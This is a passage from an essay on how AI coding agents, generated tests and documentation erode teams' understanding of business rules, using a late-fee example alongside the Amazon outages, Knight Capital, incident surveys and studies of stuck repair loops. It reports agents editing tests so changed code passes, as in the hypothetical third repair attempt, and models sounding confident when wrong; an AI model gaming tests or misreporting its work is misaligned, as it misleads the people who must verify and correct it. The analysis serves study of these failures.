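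The true rate could be higher, because the evaluators relied on code excerpts that a model had selected as evidence. As a control, the researchers also asked the model for requirements that the code did not meet, and the evaluators judged nearly all of these to be implemented. (The paper reports 73.8%, but its other figures imply 38 out of 41.) Korn and colleagues conclude that the model failed to follow the instruction. The evaluators may instead have accepted the requirements too readily because the model showed them code that seemed to support them.

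The study by Agrawal and colleagues is the largest of these and the hardest to interpret. They extracted 1,612 rules from 14 services, then compared some of them with developers' notes on more than 100 defects in five of those services. The developers often named the rule that a defect had broken, and the extraction system had never seen their notes. The researchers matched 115 extracted rules to the notes, which is good evidence that those rules are real. If the five services were of average size, the 115 are about a fifth of the rules extracted from them.

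The comparison doesn't show how many rules the system missed, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify completeness. Their system also largely leaves out rules outside the main program code, such as those in procedures stored in a database. *Reversa* (2026), a paper on another extraction system, similarly warns about rules hidden in databases. Cognizant has a commercial interest in this work, and its claim to cut costs by over 98% rests on an estimate of what manual work would have cost.

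Colombo and colleagues have no correct documentation to compare against, so they use agreement between models to decide which summaries an expert should check. Three models summarise the same code. A fourth compares each of two summaries with the third and gives each pair a verdict and a score from 0 to 10. The overall confidence is the average of the two scores. A disagreement counts as zero, and there is a further deduction if both comparisons show strong disagreement. If one comparison shows full agreement and the other shows disagreement, the confidence is 5 and a person reviews the summary.

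Comparing the output of three different models should catch many misreadings of what the code does, because different models are less likely to misread a condition in the same way. It is less useful for explaining why the code does it. All three models would be given the same unexplained K and might produce the same guess, "premium customers". Their agreement would then give an invented reason a high confidence score.

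### Code, tests and documentation from the same model

Suppose an agent has deleted the group K condition, and the company then asks it for documentation and tests. The agent writes in the documentation that every customer pays 30 euros once an invoice is 30 days overdue. It also writes a test to check that a group K customer with an invoice 40 days overdue pays 30 euros. The code, test and documentation agree, but only because they repeat the same mistake. If a programmer later restores the exemption, the test will fail and the code will contradict the documentation. Cognizant's system would make matters worse, because it treats tests as correct when its sources conflict.

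*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often faults escape in this way. The researchers collected faulty solutions that five models had written for short programming tasks, leaving out those that failed more than half of the reference tests. The models then wrote tests, either in a session that already contained the faulty code or in a new session with only the task description. Tests written in the session with the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new session. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect.

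Adding the task description to the code hardly helped, so the models apparently relied on the code even when they were told what it should do. Asking them to summarise the code before writing tests didn't help either. A team can't count on coverage, the share of the code that tests run, to reveal the problem. The tests in this experiment ran over 90% of the lines in almost every setting, and *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) warns that coverage measured on faulty code may be a poor indicator of whether the tests will catch the fault.

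*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found the same problem with real bugs from open-source Java projects. One method was supposed to treat two texts as equal if they contained the same characters, even if the program stored them as different types. The faulty version returned "false" for such a pair, and a model wrote a test that required "false".

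Their remedy also uses documentation written by a model. The model first describes what the code is meant to do, with a warning that the code may contain errors, and then writes tests from this description without seeing the code. This produced fewer tests that enforced a bug and more that caught one, but only when the researchers removed the code completely. Konstantinou and colleagues found no benefit from summaries, possibly because their summaries described the code as it was, including its faults.

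The remedy works best when a model can infer the purpose from something other than the faulty lines. The Java method's name, `equals`, indicates much of what it should do. Once the group K condition is gone, nothing in the late-fee function suggests that anyone is exempt, so the model would describe a fee for everybody. If the condition were still there, a model looking for mistakes might even treat the exemption as a mistake.

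A written rule from a person helps, but it isn't enough by itself. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), researchers gave models a description of the intended behaviour and inputs known to trigger the faults. The resulting tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults, and the study concludes that people need to check the tests' expected results. For the late fee, someone who knows the contract would have to confirm that the expected charge for group K is zero.

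### The Amazon outages of March 2026

Documentation written by people can also mislead an AI tool, as happened at Amazon in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week.

On 2 March, Amazon customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says that this led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon's AI tool Q was partly responsible. On 5 March, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account information during a six-hour outage. According to the documents, as reported by NDTV, the outage lost Amazon 6.3 million orders and was caused by a change that somebody made without following the formal documentation and approval process. NDTV doesn't mention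 AI as a cause of this outage.

Amazon discussed the incidents at a meeting on 10 March. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the meeting's briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg adds that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, also planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for their AI-assisted changes.

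Amazon disputed much of this in a public statement. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting a user's error have such a broad effect. It also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

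For 90 days, Amazon required two reviewers and more documentation for changes to about 335 critical systems. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports these rules alongside Amazon's denial that senior engineers had to approve every AI-assisted change. The rules are consistent with the denial because they applied to code changes in general.

Together, these reports don't establish that AI caused Amazon to lose 6.3 million orders. Amazon's statement doesn't identify the incident that involved the wiki. It may have been the 2 March incident, since the internal documents reportedly name Q as a contributor, but none of these reports links that incident to the wiki. The briefing note's "trend" covered several months, while Amazon's statement covers only the recent incidents, so the two accounts partly describe different events.

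The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked Amazon for distinguishing between an AI that writes bad code and one that gives bad advice. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the distinction. The distinction still affects the choice of remedy, because stricter checks on AI-written code would not correct an outdated wiki. The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly. But a wiki page often shows the date of its last edit, and a reader can notice other outdated passages, while an AI tool's answer may omit both clues.

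### Generated explanations and real understanding

Storey warns that even accurate documentation can make cognitive debt harder to detect. When a team has a model write its explanations as well as its code, the documents look like evidence of understanding, although nobody has done the thinking that normally goes into them. A manager who sees forty pages on the invoicing program, for example, will probably assume that somebody on the team could explain it. One warning sign, according to Storey, is that newcomers struggle despite the documentation, because it covers what the code does but not why, and their colleagues can't help them.

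Storey offers no measurements to support this warning, but it is consistent with Balepur and colleagues' experiment, in which asking the agent for explanations was not associated with better understanding.

Defenders of generated documentation reply that most teams have nothing better. Developers seldom write down what they learn about their code, as the Microsoft survey showed, and Colombo and colleagues report that the vast majority of old COBOL programs lack adequate comments or other documentation. For these teams, an explanation on demand replaces a document that is missing or outdated. If the model works from the current code, its explanation also can't go out of date the way Amazon's wiki did. Storey acknowledges that practitioners disagree. Some think AI can uncover unstated knowledge, while others think the main value of documentation is what people learn by writing it.

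AI-written documentation can describe what software does, as its defenders say. A new programmer who wants to know which invoices carry a fee will get a better answer from a model that reads the code than from a ten-year-old manual. But the model can't explain why group K is exempt from the fee.

Generated documentation would be safer if models marked unknown reasons as unknown. The entry for group K could read "Exempt from the late fee. No reason found in the code or its history." A company could then ask the people who deal with its customers about such entries and keep the answers in decision records. This would take more than the hour per service that Agrawal and colleagues allow, but most rules, unlike the exceptions for particular customers, don't need a special explanation. The account manager can answer the question about group K only while still working for the company.

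## Finding the cause after a failure

If testing, review and documentation all miss a mistake, somebody has to trace it from the software's faulty behavior. They compare what the program did with what it should have done. AI agents can search the program's records very quickly, but those records cover only what it did, so somebody still has to know what the business rules required.

### A complaint about a late fee

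Suppose the agent's change to the fee code has been live for a month, and a group K customer complains about a late fee of 30 euros. Nothing has crashed and no alarm has gone off, because the program normally charges late fees. Such silent failures seem to be common. Knaisoma cites a survey by the vendor NeuBird, with 1,039 responses, in which 78% of organisations had had at least one incident that set off no alert.

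Getting from the complaint to a safe repair takes roughly six steps.

| Step | In the late-fee case | What a person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the symptom | A clerk reads the complaint and decides whether to pass it on | That this charge could be wrong |
| Recall what should happen | Group K pays no late fee | The promise in the contract |
| Form a hypothesis | The customer's record is in the wrong group, or somebody changed the fee code | How the program works |
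| Test it | Check the customer's group, then compare group K's invoices before and after the latest release | How to read the data and the code's history |
| Choose a repair | Put the exemption back but keep the new fee of 30 euros | Which parts of the change the company wanted |
| Predict side effects | A test will fail, and the company owes refunds | What else relies on the wrong rule |

Forming and testing a hypothesis takes mostly technical knowledge. The other four steps require a mental model of the business rules, and the diagnosis can fail at the first of them. If the clerk checks the documentation that the agent wrote after deleting the exemption, they will read that every customer pays 30 euros. The clerk will then tell the customer that the charge is correct, no programmer will hear about it, and the company will wrongly add the charge to another 120 invoices the next month.

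Once a programmer knows that group K should be exempt, the cause is easy to find, because the wrong fees all start with one release and its diff shows the deleted condition. The repair is easier to get wrong. Undoing the whole pull request would restore the exemption but also cut everybody else's fee back to 25 euros. Restoring only the condition would make the agent's test fail, since it checks that group K pays, and a programmer who trusts that test may think the repair is wrong. Neither repair returns the 3,600 euros. As paddo points out, nobody can undo a payment, so a company has to correct it with another transaction.

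Programmers rarely work through these steps in order. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (Starr and Storey, 2026) reviews earlier models of debugging, including one by Katz and Anderson in which a programmer understands the system, tests it, locates the error and fixes it. Gilmore objected that programmers gain much of their understanding while searching for the error. Vessey found that experts often started without a hypothesis. They worked out what correct behaviour would be and saw the error as a departure from it, so the second step in the table is the basis for the rest.

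Participants in debugging experiments usually know from the start what the program should have done. In one experiment that Starr and Storey describe, 12 professional engineers diagnosed 27 real bugs and gave essentially the same explanation for each. They rated four as very difficult because the original programmers had left certain flags, functions or data structures undocumented. But every bug came with a report and a failing test, so the engineers didn't have to work out the correct behavior themselves. The programmer in the late-fee case has no failing test and may have only a complaint from a customer who doesn't want to pay.

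### The Theory of Troubleshooting

Starr and Storey studied what developers think and feel while trying to explain unexpected behaviour. Starr interviewed 27 professional developers, with 570 years of experience between them, for about an hour each and asked them to describe a recent problem. They suspected that troubleshooting causes mental fatigue, so Starr asked only how the developers had felt and left them to raise fatigue themselves.

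They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build a theory from interviews instead of testing an existing one. Starr attached short descriptive labels to passages in the transcripts, 1,032 of them in the first 12 interviews, and sorted the labels into broader categories. The other 15 interviews added detail but no new categories to the core of the theory. Starr revised the diagrams after participants commented on drafts in seven follow-up interviews.

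According to the theory, troubleshooting starts with confusion, when a developer's mental model can't explain what the program did. A developer who knows at once what caused an error simply fixes it. A confused developer thinks of things to try, makes a small change or runs a test, and looks at the result. A result that only rules something out still counts as progress. Developers feel stuck when they run out of things to try.

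People looking for the cause of a failure choose what to try using what Starr and Storey call experiential intuition, a sense of where the fault might be that comes from similar failures and familiarity with that part of the code. This intuition can mislead them when a new problem looks like an old one. One participant dealt with this by questioning every assumption about how the system works.

Several participants found this work more tiring than writing features. One described being so tired that they misread code while feeling certain they had read it correctly. Starr and Storey explain the fatigue with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's model of attention as a limited resource. An unexpected event draws extra attention automatically, so a long period of confusion uses it up faster than routine work does. Participants recommended taking breaks. One had been walking to lunch when they thought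 of something new to check, and another had been in the shower.

If the theory is right, AI-written code should be harder to troubleshoot, because the developer isn't familiar enough with it to know where to look first. Starr and Storey cite an experiment in which 24 people each did one task with an early version of GitHub Copilot and another without it. They finished about a minute sooner on average with Copilot, but three failed to complete their Copilot task because debugging took too long. All 12 who tried to repair generated code said it was harder than repairing their own. This is consistent with Shen and Tamkin's quiz, in which AI users fell furthest behind on debugging questions.

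The interviews don't compare AI-written code with other code, and they rely on participants' memories. Starr, who had already written a book about troubleshooting, recruited some of the participants through a personal network. Nobody measured attention or fatigue. The theory believably describes what diagnosis is like for experienced developers, but it doesn't show how much harder AI makes it.

A programmer who has never heard of the contract might not investigate a complaint from group K. They expect customers with overdue invoices to pay a fee, so the charge doesn't confuse them and they may see no reason to look into it.

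Starr and Storey also suggest that rising troubleshooting time could be a warning sign that a team is losing its understanding of a system. Such a sign would be useful because cognitive debt tends not to show up in failed builds or in bugs after release, as Storey observes in *Cognitive debt*. Starr and Storey haven't tested the idea, though, and troubleshooting can also take longer simply because a system has grown.

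### Knight Capital's old code

In August 2012, before coding agents existed, the US broker Knight Capital lost over 460 million dollars in 45 minutes of faulty trading. The case shows that a gap in understanding can do damage during a repair even when no agent wrote the code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a piece of code called Power Peg.

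Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. One of its methods, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. This left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was filled, but they didn't retest it.

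In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked.

When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent orders continuously. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

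While the staff looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The SEC wrote that this "worsened the problem", because incoming orders still carried the flag and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

The SEC doesn't explain why the staff did this. They probably blamed the new code, which was sensible because the trouble began on the day the new programme started. Removing the latest change is also a common first repair. But on those seven servers, only the new code kept the flag from starting Power Peg. To predict the effect of removing it, somebody had to know that the flag had two meanings and that the old code no longer stopped by itself.

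Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent 97 automatic e-mails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. They named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails were a clue to the cause, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem later. They would have meant most to someone who remembered Power Peg, a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

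The SEC (2013) blamed missing controls. Knight did not require a second technician to check installations, had no automatic limit on its total exposure, and had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It paid 12 million dollars to settle the charges. An automatic cut-off would have prevented most of the loss even if nobody at Knight had understood Power Peg. But a cut-off only works for something the company knows how to measure, such as total exposure. It would probably miss the late fees for group K, which add up to a small sum that looks like ordinary income.

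Old defects still cause failures this way. In October 2025, according to paddo, valid customer settings triggered a dormant bug in Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that routes web traffic, and caused an outage of eight and a half hours.

### Incident surveys from 2026

Most of the available figures on whether AI-written code fails more often than other code, and whether people need longer to repair it, come from surveys that software vendors commissioned.

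New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) includes the full survey of 200 engineering leaders that paddo cites. Hanover Research ran the survey for New Relic, which sells monitoring software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in October on the engineering management site LeadDev, describes a second survey, commissioned by the debugging company Undo. The code review company Qodo published a third in *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026). *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds* (Knowles, 2026) describes a fourth, from Lightrun, which sells tools for debugging live systems.

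| Sponsor | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| New Relic | 200 US technology decision-makers, all managers or above | 78% report more production incidents over 12 months |
| Undo | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies | 81% report an incident or outage "linked to" AI coding tools in six months |
| Qodo | 500 engineers and engineering leaders at large US companies | 89% report at least one AI-related production incident |
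| Lightrun | 200 reliability and operations leaders in the US, UK and EU | 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production |

All four sponsors sell products for the problem they asked about. New Relic calls the gap between how AI-written code looks in review and how it performs "the strategic opening for the observability category" (observability means monitoring what software does as it runs).

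The 81% and 89% don't show which kind of code fails more often, because a large company that writes half its code with AI will almost certainly have some incident involving that code within six months, just as it will have one involving code that people wrote. paddo describes New Relic's 78% as a figure for incidents traceable to AI-written code, but New Relic's chart labels the item only "Number of production incidents". New Relic also reports that companies now release software more often. A company that doubles its releases will have about twice as many incidents even if each release is as safe as before.

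Surveys like these have no comparison group and record managers' impressions, so they can't establish cause, but the headlines about them make causal claims. New Relic's press release (2026) says that AI-generated code "triggers" a rise in incidents. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) makes a similar claim based on the Undo survey, which the research firm Coleman Parkes carried out.

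The evidence on repair time is even weaker. Leaders in the Undo survey said their engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Stokel-Walker attributes this largely to AI-generated code that goes live before teams fully understand it, which the leaders put at 35% of the total. But without figures from before these companies used AI, we can't tell whether 16.9 hours is an increase. In New Relic's survey, 86% said that senior staff spend more time fixing code. Lightrun reports that 88% of companies need to redeploy software two or three times to confirm that an AI-generated fix works. None of these figures compares the time needed to repair a fault in AI-written code with the time needed for one in other code.

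New Relic's own usage data from 2025 suggests the opposite. TechIntelPro reports that customers who used New Relic's AI features resolved issues 25% faster than those who didn't, and that in May 2025 they took 26.75 minutes per issue compared with 50.23. The data comes from measurements rather than impressions, but it compares companies that chose the AI features with companies that didn't. It covers AI that helps people respond to alerts, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code. New Relic defines an "issue" as a group of related alerts, so the data can't include a fault like group K's, which triggers no alerts.

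AI could well be causing more failures while also helping people resolve the visible ones faster. The available figures can't confirm either effect.

### AI agents that investigate incidents

Several companies are building agents that do part of the diagnosis. Slides from a 2025 conference talk, published by USENIX, describe such an assistant. Given a single request, it should collect measurements, search logs (the records programs write as they run), find related tickets and instructions for known problems, and return a ranked list of possible causes with links to the evidence. It should also take under 30 seconds to list the latest release and any recent changes to settings and flags. Google's *AI in SRE* describes similar work on agents that take on complex duties for on-call engineers and on tools that add context to alerts.

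Slides from a later talk, also on the USENIX site, describe a test in which agents received over 68 gigabytes of operating data and tried to find the causes of 335 real failures in three companies' systems. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 38 right (11.34%). That model dates from 2024 and is far behind those available at the end of 2026, so current agents probably do much better. The slides also report that the models sounded confident whether or not they were right, so a wrong answer can easily mislead engineers during an outage.

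More recently, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, said in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that Claude is superhuman at reading logs but still struggles to distinguish a cause from something that merely happened at the same time. In the late-fee example, the release that removed the exemption also raised the fee from 25 to 30 euros, so an agent that sees complaints rise after the release might wrongly blame the higher price.

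In the Undo survey, 93% of leaders said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis. Each of them may have seen only one such case among hundreds of diagnoses, and Undo sells software for finding the causes of failures. A wrong diagnosis can also come from an agent accurately repeating an outdated document, as an AI tool at Amazon did.

If somebody tells an agent that group K should pay no late fee and asks why they were charged, it could search the code's history and find the deleted condition within minutes. Without being told the rule, it might compare the charge with the current code, test and documentation, and report that the program is working as intended.

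### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

These agents will do best on common failures, which leaves the unusual ones to people. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in automated industrial plants in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate what they can and leave operators to take over when the automation fails, so operators need more skill than before but get less practice. A conference talk published by InfoQ quotes Bainbridge's concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of operators who had once run the plant by hand. Later operators would never have had the chance to learn those skills.

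InfoQ (2026) applies this to software failures under the name "Leftover Principle". Suppose five engineers share 100 incidents a year, 10 of them hard, so each engineer handles 20, including two hard ones. If an agent takes over the 90 easy ones, each engineer handles only the two hard ones and has no easy ones to learn from.

The same change would make troubleshooting time a less reliable sign of declining understanding. If an easy incident takes one hour and a hard one takes ten, the average time for the incidents people handle rises from 1.9 hours to 10, even though nobody has forgotten anything. A team would have to compare incidents of similar difficulty to see whether its understanding had declined.

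Engineers who work on incidents expect people to lose knowledge of the system before they lose debugging skill. Great Circle (2026) argues that somebody who worked on a service last week will notice a discrepancy that a person relying on AI tools would miss, and that the ability to debug methodically fades later. Engineers at PagerDuty, a company that sells incident response software, likewise predict that people will lose the "easy" practice that keeps them familiar with a system. They also expect AI code review to be better than human review on average but worse in the rare cases that engineers get woken up to fix.

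Asking the author may not help either. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache describes the oldest move in incident response as looking up who wrote the broken code and talking to them. Responders can still find a name, but that person may not know how the code works if they prompted an AI to write it.

These are predictions from experience, and some of the people making them sell incident tools. None of them measured whether engineers who use AI investigators get worse at diagnosis. The InfoQ talk also offers a possible counterexample to Bainbridge's argument, since compilers took over writing machine instructions and few programmers now miss that skill. But programmers can usually rely on a compiler without checking its output, and the rules it follows are public. If incident agents became equally reliable at finding technical causes, engineers could safely forget much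 of that skill too, though they would still need somebody to tell them about group K.

Other engineers would rather limit the damage than depend on anybody's diagnosis, so that they can restore service before looking for the cause. In September 2026, paddo recommended releasing changes to a few users first and preparing switches that turn a feature off. The payments company Stripe released changes to its payment services 5,978 times in one year, and its systems automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases (18%) because they failed a check. Stripe doesn't say how many of these were false alarms, but it kept its services available more than 99.999% of the time.

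A switch to shut off or reverse a release would have helped Knight more than remembering Power Peg better, if it had stopped the router completely instead of bringing back the old code. It would do little for group K, because an automatic check reverses a release only if someone has defined what counts as wrong. In the late-fee program, a customer is the first to notice the fault, and the repair depends on whether the clerk who reads the complaint believes it.

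## Redirecting a model that is stuck

A model may fail to repair a fault even after somebody has found and described it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, six of the 33 interviewees described feeding error messages back to a model and getting new code that didn't work either, which one of them called a "spiral". They ended up with no usable code and no better understanding of the problem.

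A model is stuck when it keeps changing the code without getting closer to a correct program. This can look like progress because each attempt may produce a different error. Sometimes a repair brings back a fault that an earlier repair removed, or the model alters a test so that it passes while the program stays wrong. Unlike a developer who has run out of ideas, a model will nearly always produce another change when asked.

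### Four failed repairs and one sentence

Suppose the clerk believes the customer from group K and passes the complaint to a programmer who has never heard of the contract. The programmer gives a coding agent the customer's invoice, which is 40 days overdue, and asks it to remove the wrong fee. The agent finds the same fee in the code, tests and documentation, 30 euros after 30 days, so it looks for a mistake elsewhere.

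| Attempt | The agent's guess | Its change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program counts the days wrongly | Start counting one day later | The invoice is 39 days overdue and still carries a fee of 30 euros |
| 2 | The higher fee shouldn't apply to older invoices | Charge 25 euros on invoices from before the increase | The customer still owes 25 euros |
| 3 | The fee comes too early | Charge it after 45 days and edit the tests to match | This fee disappears, but so do the fees of all customers who are 30 to 44 days late |
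| 4 | The 30-day limit was right after all | Undo attempt 3 | The customer's fee is back |

After the first two attempts, the programmer runs the invoice again and replies "it still fails". After the third, the programmer sees the edited tests and objects that ordinary customers have to pay from day 30. The fourth attempt brings back the original fault.

The programmer then asks the account manager and tells the agent in one more sentence that an old contract promises group K customers that they will never pay late fees. The agent can now restore the condition `customer.group != "K"` and correct the test that expects group K to pay.

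The agent could learn from "It still fails" only that its latest guess was wrong. Many changes would remove the fee from this one invoice, such as a later deadline or an exemption for a single customer, and the agent couldn't tell which the company wanted. A capable agent might have found the deleted condition in the code's history, but it would still have had to guess whether the deletion was a mistake.

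### Why repeated attempts fail

All four attempts assume that the fee depends on the invoice and not on who the customer is. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how badly models cope when they have to revise an early assumption. They split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. The last piece adds that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that has already answered "three hours" then has to change its answer to five, because eight snowballs melt every hour and he gains only 12.

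Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, the average score was 90% when models received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. (The paper also gives the average drop as 39%, but a fall from 90% to 65% is 28%.) Models often proposed a finished solution too early, filled in missing details with wrong assumptions and then relied too heavily on that solution. Their best conversations were only slightly worse when the instruction came in pieces, but the gap between their best and worst ones grew a lot.

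The simulated users always supplied every necessary fact by the end, so these models had more help than the agent in the late-fee example. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the problem is models misreading what the user means, not a lack of ability. A method aimed at this mismatch significantly reduced the drop.

Failed attempts also pile up in the context window, where they can mislead the model, and the added length may lower its performance. *FronTalk* (2026) tested models on building web pages through a series of requests, with contexts that could easily exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 did well in early rounds and much worse in later ones. Lowering its token limit from 30,000 to 10,000 raised its score from 42.0 to 47.8, but it scored 76.1 when it got everything in a single request. A long context therefore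 seems to explain only a small part of this model's loss.

Error messages can mislead a model too, because the symptom they describe may be far from its cause. For example, a program that stops when it tries to print a missing address may have lost the address hours earlier. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, found that agents repaired the wrong problem in 24% of failed runs. These runs accounted for 39% of all wasted work, about twice as much per run as other failed runs. The study recommends that agents confirm a suspected cause before they continue repairing it.

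If the model is stuck because it lacks a business rule, retrying won't help, and someone who knows the rule has to provide it.

### How quickly repairs stop working

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how much each further repair attempt achieves. They gave 18 models the short Python problems of a standard benchmark called HumanEval. Each model had one attempt at writing the code and up to five at repairing it. They then fitted this curve to the results:

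E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

Here E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, E₀ is the initial effectiveness, and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln 2 / λ attempts, which is every one and a half attempts for Qwen2.5-Coder, with a λ of 0.46. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, with a λ of 1.11, each attempt is only about a third as effective as the one before. Most of the models lost 60% to 80% of their repair ability within two or three attempts. Adnan and Kuhn also cite an earlier debugging system that gained only 2.4% from 15 more attempts after its fifth.

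The curve alone doesn't show that failed attempts make a model worse, because models solve the easy problems first. Later attempts face harder problems, so effectiveness would fall even if each attempt were as good as the last. To test for this, Adnan and Kuhn ran a second experiment in which they cleared the conversation partway through and gave the model only the original problem again, keeping the total at six attempts. If the remaining problems had just been too hard, clearing the conversation would have made no difference.

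A fresh start helped some models. It raised the share of problems solved from 72.6% to 82.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84.1% to 92.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Stronger models gained less. Devstral solved one more of the 164 problems with a later restart and one fewer with an earlier restart. The researchers also used results on the same problems to choose when to restart, and a programmer in the middle of a repair doesn't have that information.

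These were small or old models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, too quickly to fit a curve. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that models trained to reason step by step keep more of their repair ability, because Phi-4-reasoning gained 22 percentage points from repairs and the ordinary Phi-4 gained 10. But Phi-4-reasoning started with far more unsolved problems. It repaired 54% of them, while Phi-4 repaired 59% of its own, so the comparison doesn't favour the reasoning model.

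### Which runs recover

Agents often make mistakes on larger tasks, so a mistake alone does not show that an agent is stuck. In *Failure as a Process*, agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Signs of error were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones, but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before recovery became impossible. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, because a clear error is easier to respond to than a confusing one. Most failed runs continued long after they could no longer succeed.

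A long run isn't a reliable warning sign either. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that longer runs were associated with success or failure depending on whether the analysis controlled for the agent or for task difficulty. An agent's early actions were more informative. Agents that read the relevant code before editing it and put more work into checking their changes succeeded more often. A monitoring program could detect a premature edit within the first ten steps. The study also found that agents kept to the same strategy whatever the task, which helps explain why they don't slow down and investigate when a problem is unusual.

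*Wink* (2026) describes a system that automatically sends a correction to a coding agent when the agent misbehaves. In a sample of runs that recovered, 39% had escaped from an infinite loop, and 26% had recovered after the system reminded the agent of the original task and gave it an updated plan. In a sample of runs that didn't recover, the agent had ignored the correction in 37%. Because the runs were sampled by outcome, these figures don't show how often corrections work. In the late-fee example, such a system might have stopped the agent from repeating itself, but the plan it suggested would also have left out the contract.

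Newer models don't all recover better. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) gave five models instructions in pieces, and all five still did worse than with complete instructions. Models that scored higher on complete instructions weren't necessarily more robust, and on programming tasks the loss varied greatly by model. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested systems that look up documents before answering, found at least one model that kept nearly all its performance.

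Training can also reduce this loss of performance. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models on the models' own answers to complete instructions. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their usual performance when the instructions came in pieces. The paper also reports that even frontier models still had the problem in May 2026.

None of these experiments measured repeated repairs by the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The closest evidence is the FeatureArc study, in which even agents built on recent models almost never noticed their own earlier mistakes.

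### How often agents need help

*Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents used by OpenAI's researchers finish a task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures.

| Tasks | Completed without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% in October, 23% in March |
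| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% from August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% from August to mid-October |

The success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but more than half of them still failed or needed a person's help. Variation between kinds of work matters just as much to a company estimating how much help its agents will need, because an average of 46% could include one job that agents handle well and another that they usually can't finish alone.

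OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the figures may overstate how much the agents have improved. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers still criticised the agents' judgment. These are also research tasks at a company whose staff know both the models and the code unusually well, so the figures can't be used to predict how agents will do on twenty-year-old invoicing software.

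People evidently rescue many tasks that agents would not have finished alone, so the figures don't mean that every other task was a loss. According to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in an earlier OpenAI report had needed human intervention, although OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts.

### Ways to intervene

People who work with agents can redirect a stuck model in several ways, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

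| Intervention | Evidence | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a fresh session | Adnan and Kuhn found gains on short problems | Anyone |
| Return to the last working version | Indirect | Anyone, if the tests cover the fault |
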